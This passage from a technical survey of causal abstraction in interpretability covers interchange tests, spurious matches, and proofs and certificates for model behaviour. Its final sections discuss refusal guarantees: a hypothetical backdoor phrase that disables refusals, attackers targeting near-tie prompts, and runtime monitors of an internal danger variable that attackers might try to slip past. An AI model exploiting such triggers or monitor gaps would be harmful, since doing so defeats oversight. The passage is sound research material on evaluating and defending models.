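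These totals overstate the real disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if one layer computes a value and the next layer copies it, a swap can succeed in both places, and both explanations are true. The test for circuit interpretations is also weaker than interchange interventions, since an interpretation only has to fit the activations that the circuit produces. The perfect scores for two different XOR algorithms are more troubling, because both algorithms passed the test that researchers use to choose between them.

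It is also unclear how much of this carries over to language models. To test a larger network, Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run such a search on a whole language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

### Inputs that always vary together

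Rival descriptions can also pass because two variables never vary independently in the test inputs. Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂. One hidden neuron copies x₁, a second copies x₂, and the output copies the first neuron. If the only test inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), a high-level model in which the output comes from x₂ can pass. In this model, an intermediate variable copies x₂, and the output copies the intermediate variable. We match the intermediate variable to the first hidden neuron.

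This false description passes every test. On both inputs, the hidden neuron has the value the description predicts, and setting it to 0 or 1 changes the output as predicted. The abstraction map is simple, and the network never enters an unusual state. The mistake appears only on an input such as (1, 0), where the description predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

Restricting the description to inputs where x₁ = x₂ makes its predictions true, but it still gives the wrong cause. Such a condition is also easy to overlook in practice. If every dangerous request in a test set contains the word "synthesise" and no harmless request does, a description that says the model responds to danger will score the same as one that says it responds to the word.

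### When several descriptions are harmless

Some researchers see no need for a single correct explanation. Méloux et al. describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. They think stating these goals settles the dispute between Makelov et al. and Wu et al. They also point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but give the same experimental predictions.

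The comparison works when the rival descriptions agree on everything that matters to the user. If two algorithms match a network's outputs on every input in a domain, they imply the same behavioural laws there, so someone who only needs those laws can use either. Similarly, someone who wants to change a model's answers can use a parasite feature if it reliably changes them.

The Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian make the same predictions, so no experiment can choose between them, but most of the rival accounts in this section disagree about some prediction. If Llama carried the one using the plane that Sutter and colleagues found, removing that plane should have ruined the model's addition. If a successful edit showed where GPT-2 XL stores a fact, edits to other layers should have failed. The two accounts of the network with correlated inputs make different predictions whenever the inputs differ.

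The disagreement can matter in practice. Suppose a company finds a direction that seems to encode whether the user is a child, and swapping along it makes its model refuse more often. The company might then train the model to recognise children more accurately, expecting this to improve its refusals. If the match is spurious, the model's ordinary refusals never depended on its estimate of the user's age, and the training could leave them unchanged.

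Méloux and colleagues consider choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. Testing an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results is more informative, as Feucht and colleagues did when they copied activations from month questions into addition prompts.

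## What an intermediate score conceals

Most interchange tests on trained networks produce a score between chance and 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that such scores are hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the description could be mostly right or completely misleading.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average, so very different patterns of failure can produce the same score. Suppose we test a description on every ordered pair from 1,000 inputs. In one network, each swap has a 30% chance of failing, whatever the inputs. In another, every swap among 837 of the inputs succeeds, and every swap that involves any of the other 163 fails. Both networks score about 70%. The description is unreliable everywhere in the first network, but in the second it is exact for the 837 inputs,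 and anyone who could recognise those inputs could rely on it for them.

### Linking inputs that pass in both directions

Geiger and colleagues had already looked for such a set in 2021, when they found 383 examples on which swaps in BERT always matched their algorithm. But one failed swap is enough to break up a perfect set. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a more tolerant method with four steps:

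1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the description.
2. Link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the outputs that the high-level model predicts.
3. Search the resulting graph for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have links. Remove that group and repeat if necessary. The inputs left at the end form the last group.
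4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest group is computationally hard, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely linked. This method can miss a larger group.

Scattered failures also leave some dense groups by luck, and Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2018), in *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, prove how large these are. Suppose each pair among n inputs has a link with probability p, independently of the others. For large n, the largest group in which at least a share γ of the pairs have links (with γ above p) almost certainly has one of the two whole-number sizes closest to

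(2/α)(ln n − ln ln n + ln(eα/2)) + 1/2, where α = γ ln(γ/p) + (1 − γ) ln((1 − γ)/(1 − p)).

In the first network, both directions succeed for 0.7² = 49% of pairs, and the formula gives a largest group of about 16 inputs. In the second, the largest group has at least 837. Groups that form by chance could be larger when inputs differ in how easily they can be swapped, as real inputs do, but *Quasi-cliques in inhomogeneous random graphs* (2020) shows that their size still stays within a narrow range.

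### A place that tracks one branch of a formula

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a task with a known formula. They trained GPT-2 Small to read six symbols and judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true. A is true when the third and fifth symbols differ, B when the first and sixth differ, and C when the second and fourth match. Each of the three is true about half the time. The network answered 99.7% of test examples correctly.

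The first high-level model had only one variable, the final answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found the answer almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, but it also found a partial match at an earlier token in layer 7, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The dense group for this partial match consisted mainly of inputs on which "A and B" is false. On those inputs the answer equals C, so a location that stores only C appears to store the answer.

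A short calculation supports this explanation. If the place stores only C, the network's output after a swap is true when "A and B" is true in the base or C is true in the source. According to the description, the output should match the source's answer. It does so whenever C is true in the source, and otherwise only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs. The expected agreement is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or about 81% of swaps, close to the observed 78%.

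The researchers then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate step. Using DAS, they found an almost perfect match for this step at one token and a partial match at an earlier one. In the dense group for the partial match, A was always false, which suggested splitting the step into A and B. After two rounds, they had recovered the whole formula, starting from a high-level model that contained only the answer.

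Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two formulas always give the same answer. The near-perfect match for "A and B" supports this, but a failed search for "A or C" would make the case stronger. They knew which formula they were looking for, but in a language model, someone would have to work out what the inputs in a group have in common.

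### The ends of a list and the middle

The second case uses Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google that had not been trained for the task. The prompt gave it ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled one of the containers. The high-level model finds the position of the relevant statement and looks up the person at that position. If the source question is about the second statement, copying the position from the source into the base should make Gemma output the second person in the base's list.

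Li and colleagues sampled 512 prompts that Gemma answered correctly and swapped the model's whole internal state at the last token in layer 15 between pairs of prompts. The swap succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs. If those pairs were scattered at random, the largest densely connected group would have about eight prompts. The group they found consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. If each position is equally common, about 205 of the 512 prompts ask about one of those four statements.

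They trained two classifiers to pick out suitable new prompts. One used only the statement's position and learned to accept the first three positions and the last. In the region it selected, IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs succeeded in both directions. The other used features from a sparse autoencoder. In its region, the figures were 98% and 97%.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found the difference between the ends and the middle by plotting results for each position. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma, with lists of 20 statements, position alone explained only about 20% of the results in the middle. Many of the wrong answers there came from nearby positions, but IIA counts those answers as complete failures.

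They explain the results for the middle of the list with two more mechanisms, and they designed swaps for which all three mechanisms predict different answers. In one example, the base lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. If the swap carries over Ann's position in the source, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the base. If it carries over the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it carries over a pointer to the source's answer, it should be "pie". The name and the pointer had much more influence in the middle of long lists than at the ends.

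### Cities that share a language

The third case had the lowest overall score. Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state that represents the language people speak in a city. They used a version of DAS that trains swaps to change the language without changing other facts, such as the country and time zone. On new examples, IIA was 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were linked.

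The graph nevertheless contained two dense groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. IIA was about 98% within each group and very low among the remaining cities. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features predicted with 90% accuracy which group a new city belonged to.

These 98% scores are much less impressive than the ones for lists. If both cities are English-speaking, the description predicts that the model will still say "English" after the swap, so a swap that did nothing would also succeed. Such a swap would also produce a graph much like the observed one, with links only between cities that share a language. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned coordinates do not represent language in general. The groups account for the 14.3%, but they are not evidence that the description is right about English or Spanish.

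### Using a different description for each region

A researcher who finds several regions can use a different high-level model in each. Pîslar and colleagues call the result a combined causal model. For the sum a + b + c, it might compute a + b first when a is at most 3, compute b + c first when a is between 4 and 6, and leave the intermediate steps unspecified when a is larger.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the complete sum. Between those layers, separate numbers and partial sums all gave intermediate scores, so no single algorithm with a real intermediate step fitted every input.

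A model whose only intermediate variable is the final answer makes no claim about the steps, and this trivial model scored 100% at every layer. A combined model can therefore reach any desired accuracy by assigning enough inputs to the trivial model, so accuracy has to be reported with coverage, the share of inputs assigned to the other models. Requiring higher accuracy usually lowers coverage.

Pîslar and colleagues measured this trade-off on a second task, a set of 64 logical expressions. When they required an IIA of 100%, no single model covered more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so the lower threshold could not distinguish between them.

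Some of the improvement is automatic, because the procedure assigns as many inputs as it can to the best single model before assigning the rest to the others. A combination therefore never covers fewer inputs than its best model does alone. Accuracy is also measured only on swaps between inputs assigned to the same model, so if two models each cover half of the inputs, half of all possible swaps go untested. The researchers assigned inputs by looking at swaps among all 64, so coverage of 88% means a list of 56 inputs, which may not follow any rule that can be stated.

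Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a model that adds up the influence of the position, the name and the pointer, with weights that depend on where each one points in the list. They fitted it to 70% of 8,000 probability distributions over possible answers, each an average over 150 swaps, and tested it on another 15%. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, it scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability (0.50). This is good evidence that the combined model describes average behaviour, but it doesn't show how well the model predicts individual swaps.

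### Whether choosing the inputs makes any description look good

Any description can score well on inputs chosen because it works on them, and a group with only one such input always passes. Comparing a group's size with what chance would produce rules out the smallest groups, but a stronger check is to predict which new inputs belong to the group before running any swaps on them. If failures are scattered at random, no feature of an input can predict membership, and the new inputs will score no better than average. Gemma's 90% and 98% are much higher than its overall rate, so the difference between the ends and the middle of a list is not due to chance in the first sample.

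Describing the region as "the first three statements and the last" adds something to prediction alone, because we can apply this rule without running the model, and the position curves support it independently of the graph. The two studies share an author and a model, so this is not a fully separate replication. The sparse autoencoder classifier gives better scores, but we have to run Gemma and inspect its activations to tell whether a prompt qualifies. We also need to know how many prompts a classifier accepts, because accepting fewer can often raise its score.

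When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the lists with about 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first statement. The second and third positions would probably no longer qualify under the rule. The classifiers were scored on new prompts of the same kind as the old ones, so their scores could not have revealed this.

The groups of cities show that a region can be predictable and easy to describe but still provide no evidence for the description. We therefore also need to know how often a swap would succeed if it changed nothing. The table gives estimates of this rate, assuming that all positions in the list are equally common and that all values of C are too.

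| Group | Swaps that succeeded | Expected successes if swaps changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Logic task, "A and B" false | At least 98% | 50% |
| List, first three and last positions | 90% | 25% |
| English-speaking cities | About 98% | About 100% |

The list result is the most convincing of the three. In the logic task, the swaps have a clear effect, but the description is wrong about what the network stores. "This place stores the answer" and "this place stores C" make the same predictions when "A and B" is false, so only inputs outside the group, where "A and B" is true, can distinguish them.

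The network may use the same procedure on both sides of a boundary between groups. In the logic task, a single formula accounts for both groups, and the boundary appears because the first description left out a step. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with circuits. The researchers gave five Pythia models a copying task with common or rare tokens and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits looked different for different token frequencies, but connections found with one frequency also helped with others, and swaps between frequencies succeeded. The same tests detected a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules.

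The opposite mistake is also possible, because a circuit with a high score can combine two mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for circuits in a version of Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 meant that a circuit matched the full model, and 0 meant that it did no better than removing the circuit. The circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a list task like Gemma's, and the circuit for the list task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on lists.

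Rai and colleagues then grouped examples by which connections mattered most and compared the results with random grouping. They focused on seven pairs of task variants for which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Their method produced a clear division in four of these pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, while random grouping produced a division in two. For the other 129 pairs, their method was not consistently better than random grouping. Comparing interchange graphs with random grouping would also be useful, especially when the proposed boundary is less obvious than the two ends of a list.

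## From a passed test to a guarantee about behaviour

A company that has tested an account of how its model recognises dangerous requests may want to promise that the model will refuse them. To get from the account to the promise, it needs an argument of this form:

1. The high-level model obeys the behavioural law.
2. The high-level model abstracts the network on a domain D, under a set of interventions I, with an error of at most α.
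3. Therefore, the network obeys the law on D to within α.

### When the conclusion follows

When α is 0, the argument is valid if the abstraction covers ordinary runs, in which nobody intervenes inside the network, and sorts inputs and outputs into the categories used in the law. So the law that three even digits give an even sum also holds for any network that the adding algorithm exactly summarises.

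When α is a worst-case error above 0, a law that holds for the algorithm may fail for the network. If the network's output can differ from the algorithm's by 1, the network may answer 11 where the algorithm answers 12, and the law about even numbers fails. If the difference is always below 0.5, we can round the output and recover the law. Errors can also add up when a law compares two runs. The algorithm's output rises by exactly 1 when x₃ rises by 1, but the network's could change by anything from 1 − 2α to 1 + 2α, because its two outputs may be wrong in opposite directions.

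An average error supports only a claim about the average over the runs tested. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) averages over swaps, but a law concerns ordinary inputs. With 1,000 inputs there are a million ordered pairs, and only 1,000 of them (0.1%) swap an input with itself, which leaves the run unchanged. In principle, a network could therefore have an IIA of 99.9% and still give the wrong answer on every ordinary input. Similarly, the randomly initialised Pythia models passed the interchange test although they could not do the task.

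The claim that the high-level model obeys the law can also hide an assumption. Suppose the high-level model records whether a request is dangerous and refuses if it is. This model obeys the law by definition, because we decide which requests count as dangerous. The only uncertainty is whether the network's internal variable agrees with our labels on untested requests.

The derivation uses only the network's ordinary runs, with no swaps. So if we have checked that the two levels agree on every input in D, we have checked the law itself and don't need the high-level model. Evidence about internal steps helps establish a law only when it gives us a reason to expect agreement on inputs we haven't run, or lets us check them all with less work.

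### What a sample can support

Suppose 1,000 random swaps produce no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 0.3%, because if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of tests, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million tests without a failure.

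The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but researchers often build many pairs from a few prompts. For example, 32 prompts give 992 ordered pairs of different prompts. If some prompts make every swap involving them fail, 992 successes show only that none of the 32 is such a prompt. The 95% upper bound on the share of such prompts is then about 9%, and if the share were that high, about 17% of all swaps would fail.

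Even with independent pairs, the bound applies only to pairs drawn the same way as the tested ones. If failures are rare but occur on every request written in verse, for example, a user who writes in verse will get a failure every time. No number of random tests can bound how often someone who chooses inputs deliberately will cause a failure, unless the tests rule out every failure.

### Chains of steps

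Explanations of language models often involve several steps, and testing each one separately can make the whole explanation look more reliable than it is. Suppose an explanation has ten steps, each of which works on 98% of inputs, and the failures are independent. All ten then succeed on 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of inputs. For all ten to succeed on 98% of inputs, each step would have to work on about 99.8% of them.

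Whether the failures are independent matters less than whether each step is as reliable within the chain as it was in its own test. If each step is that reliable, all ten succeed on 80% of inputs when the failures never coincide, and on 98% when they always do. But a step that works on 98% of naturally occurring states may do much worse when an earlier step has gone wrong and passed on an unusual state. Two errors can also cancel, so the final answer may be right on more inputs than those on which every step succeeds.

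### Margins and near ties

If a high-level model outputs a score for each possible answer, we can use the scores to bound how often it disagrees with the network. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) proves such a bound for high-level models that are smaller versions of the network. Each smaller version replaces some hidden units with constants or weighted sums of the remaining units. The abstraction map keeps the remaining units and ignores the others, so there is no learned alignment map that could produce a spurious match.

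The bound depends on the network's margin, which is the gap between its highest score and its second highest. Suppose the smaller model's scores all lie within ε of the network's. The leading answer can lose at most ε and its nearest rival can gain at most ε, so the winner stays the same if the margin is more than 2ε. It follows that, for any positive ε,

IIA ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D₂/ε².

M(2ε) is the share of swaps after which the network's margin is 2ε or less. D₂ is the average squared difference between the two models' scores, summed over the possible answers. If the margin is always at least γ, the bound simplifies to IIA ≥ 1 − 4D₂/γ². The table gives this bound for D₂ = 0.01.

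| Smallest margin γ | Guaranteed IIA |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.75% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0% |

The guarantee disappears as the margin shrinks, even though the two models' scores are equally close in every row. If the network scores two answers at 5.00 and 4.99, moving each score 0.006 towards the other reverses their order. The guarantee is still limited if only some margins are small. Suppose 10% of swaps leave a margin of 1 or less. With ε = 0.5, the guaranteed IIA is 1 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 86%, and cutting D₂ to a hundredth of its value raises the guaranteed IIA only to just under 90%. To do better, we would have to choose a smaller ε and find out how many of those margins are close to zero. For a behavioural law such as refusal, the near ties are the prompts on which the model almost complies, and an attacker would look for these prompts.

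Asiaee also measured IIA directly, with 2,000 random swaps per test. In a small image classifier, keeping 75% of the 256 units in the last hidden layer gave an IIA of 85.8%, and keeping 25% gave 48.3%. In a larger classifier with 100 categories, the figures were 62.8% and 15.9%. The reduced networks are far from exact summaries of the originals, and even one with 192 units in its last hidden layer is too complicated for anyone to find a law by inspecting it. The certificate also needs values for D₂ and the margins. If these come from a sample, the certificate covers only the distribution from which the sample was drawn.

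### Proofs built from explanations

A mathematical proof can cover every input without running the model on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

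In this explanation, the attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to most. To turn this into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that take a model's weights and compute a lower bound on its accuracy. The programs use the explanation to handle many inputs at once. For the parts of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, they assume the values that would lower accuracy the most.

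There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The table compares several of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 3 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output | 2 × 10⁶ | 63.3% |
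| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 2 × 10⁶ | 0.0003% |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain inputs that use at most three of the four numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The proof needs about four million times less calculation than running every input, and its bound is guaranteed because it doesn't rely on sampling. But the bound allows for about 790,000 wrong answers, while the models make about 13,000 on average. It also covers only average accuracy, so it doesn't show which inputs a model gets right.

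The last two rows concern the same models and the same simplification. The guarantee drops from 63.3% to almost nothing because of how the proof treats the small part of the calculation that has no known structure. Gross and colleagues call this part structureless error and consider it a major obstacle. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof that has no information about their signs must allow for a total of 1. The transformers calculate attention by multiplying several matrices together. Simplifying the final product works well, but simplifying each matrix separately and assuming the worst about how the errors combine gives an error bound that is orders of magnitude too large. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

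*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. The results partly support this. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention fitted the simple description more closely. But the tightest bound came from running the model on every input, which requires no explanation, so we can judge an explanation by its bound only if we also consider the length of the proof.

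### Guarantees for small neighbourhoods

Other researchers have tried to prove guarantees for a small region of inputs instead of the whole domain. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched image classifiers for circuits whose scores stay close to the full network's when the rest of the network is set to zero. They compared circuits tested on samples with circuits that a verification program had checked for every small change to the images.

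Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits that passed on samples, depending on the dataset, agreed with the network throughout the region. This is direct evidence that a description can match a network on every tested input and fail on almost identical ones. The verified circuits all agreed throughout the region and had only about one to three more components on average, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for a sampled one. The networks were small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification methods can't handle state-of-the-art models.

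Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the idea to language models, including GPT-2 Small. They studied two attention heads that, according to earlier research, respond to repeated names. The first head showed the expected pattern on all 60 prompts and the second on 36. They then tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same token after small changes to the tokens' numerical representations. They succeeded on all 60 prompts for the first head but on only one for the second, so they could certify both heads on just one prompt.

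These regions are extremely small. By the researchers' calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, and the test of the two heads used a radius of 0.0005. So a certificate for such a region doesn't cover replacing even one word of the prompt. For deeper layers, the method also relies on an error estimate, which the researchers calculate from samples and then enlarge by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but this part of the guarantee is not fully proven.

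Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used regions that do contain rewordings. They studied sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers use as readable substitutes for parts of a language model. For each word in a sentence, they took all its synonyms and everything between them in the space of representations, and bounded how far the substitute could differ from the original. In GPT-2, both the bound and the largest difference they found by searching for bad inputs grew in later layers, so the bound's growth can't be due only to looseness.

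Training the substitute for layer 6 with verification in mind cut its bound by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of single-synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff hope to combine the guarantees for separate layers into one for a whole model, but their tools don't yet scale that far.

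### When the inputs change

None of these certificates covers a language model's behaviour on prompts very different from those researchers have examined. The argument holds for such prompts only if the model still uses the same steps. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found a way to check whether it does, one prompt at a time.

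Counterfactual simulation predicts whether a network's answer to a new prompt is right. Distributed alignment search first locates a key variable in the network, using only familiar prompts. The method then copies the variable's value from the run on the new prompt into runs on several older prompts that the network answered correctly. If the outputs change as the high-level model predicts, the network has probably computed the variable properly, and the method predicts that its answer to the new prompt is right.

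The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five kinds of task. They changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, then compared the method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the prompt's last token. Each score in the table is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

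| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence (best version) | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Identifying the recipient, new language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams, added distraction | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
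| Following an instruction, new wording | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changes Huang and colleagues tried. On familiar prompts, its advantage was smaller and less consistent. The probe did better on price ranges (0.96 to 0.91), and plain confidence did slightly better on exam questions (0.81 to 0.79). They attribute the exam result to the high-level model, which covers little more than the multiple-choice format the subjects share. Knowing the mechanism therefore seems most useful when the inputs change and the mechanism is well understood.

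This is some of the best evidence that causal abstraction can help to predict behaviour on new inputs. It supports a warning system more than a guarantee, since a score of 0.86 means a wrong answer still outranks a right one in about one comparison in seven. The method predicted correctness better as IIA rose, but not once IIA was close to 100%. Even a perfect IIA for one step can leave the final behaviour quite uncertain. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

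Another approach is to choose an abstraction that will tolerate a certain amount of change. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* does this by minimising the largest error over all distributions of background conditions within a chosen distance of the observed ones. It also proves a limit on that error. For a single intervention, the worst squared error is at most

(r_H + z + r_L‖T‖)².

Here z is the mismatch on the original data, r_L and r_H are the sizes of the allowed changes at the low and high levels, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the abstraction map can stretch a difference. For example, if z is 1, r_L and r_H are both 0.5, and ‖T‖ is 2, the limit is (0.5 + 1 + 1)² = 6.25, compared with 1 if no changes are allowed. ‖T‖ plays the same role as k did for approximate abstractions.

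In a test with coloured images of digits and heavy added noise, the error was about 22,200 for an ordinary learned abstraction and 215 for a robust one whose allowed distance came from the theory. With the allowed distance that worked best in the test, the error was 48. On battery-manufacturing data, the error fell from 320 to 297, a small improvement compared with the variation between runs. Robustness can slightly reduce accuracy when nothing changes, as it did in the simpler simulations.

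The method assumes that we already know the causal graphs and how the interventions correspond, and that the abstraction map is linear. In theory, it can also take a great deal of data to show that the true distribution lies within the chosen distance. Halving that distance takes about 2⁶ = 64 times as many samples in a model with six variables, and would take about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many with 100 variables. The guarantee would be hard to apply directly to a layer of a language model, and it covers the change that actually occurs only if that change falls within the chosen distance.

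Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. The first is that an activation predicts refusal. The second is that changing the activation alters the refusal rate on a set of prompts. The third is about what would have happened on one particular prompt if the activation had been different. They argue that researchers should state exactly which quantity they want to know, which interventions would reveal it, and which rival explanations the evidence can't separate.

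A researcher can often test a counterfactual on a particular prompt by running it in the network, so the harder problem is generalising from tested prompts to new ones. This requires specifying what stays the same when the prompts change and finding evidence that it does. Counterfactual simulation tries to provide that evidence.

### When direct testing is enough

The obvious way to test a behavioural law is to run the model. If it refuses 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, we get the same 0.3% bound as from 1,000 successful swaps, but for the law itself and not just the description. This test doesn't depend on an alignment map, can't be misled by a parasite feature and doesn't require access to the weights. If the model answers even one request, the law is not universal, whatever we believe about the model's internal steps.

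Direct testing is therefore usually the better choice when a law covers familiar prompts and allows a small failure rate, or when there are few enough inputs to try them all, as with the transformers that found the largest of four numbers. Joshi and colleagues reply to researchers who take the pragmatic view and judge methods by such measurable results that causal reasoning can still help predict when success on a benchmark will carry over to new conditions.

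Direct testing can't cover every possible prompt, and Huang and colleagues point out that the prompts a model receives can also change after its release. Only some kinds of internal evidence can help with these problems. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests unless they contain a specific ten-word phrase. Random prompts will almost certainly never include the phrase. Swapping internal activations between ordinary prompts will probably miss it too, because whatever responds to the phrase stays inactive in all of them. A proof based on the weights would have to account for that part of the model, because anything left unexplained must be assumed to behave as badly as possible. However, nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model's refusals.

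A check that runs while people use the model is more practical. A company could test refusals directly on as many kinds of prompt as possible, including ones written to get around them, and then monitor the internal variable that represents danger on new prompts. If the model stopped computing that variable in the usual way, the system could send the prompt to a person or a second model. The monitor would need its own behavioural tests, because an attacker could look for prompts that get past both it and the model.
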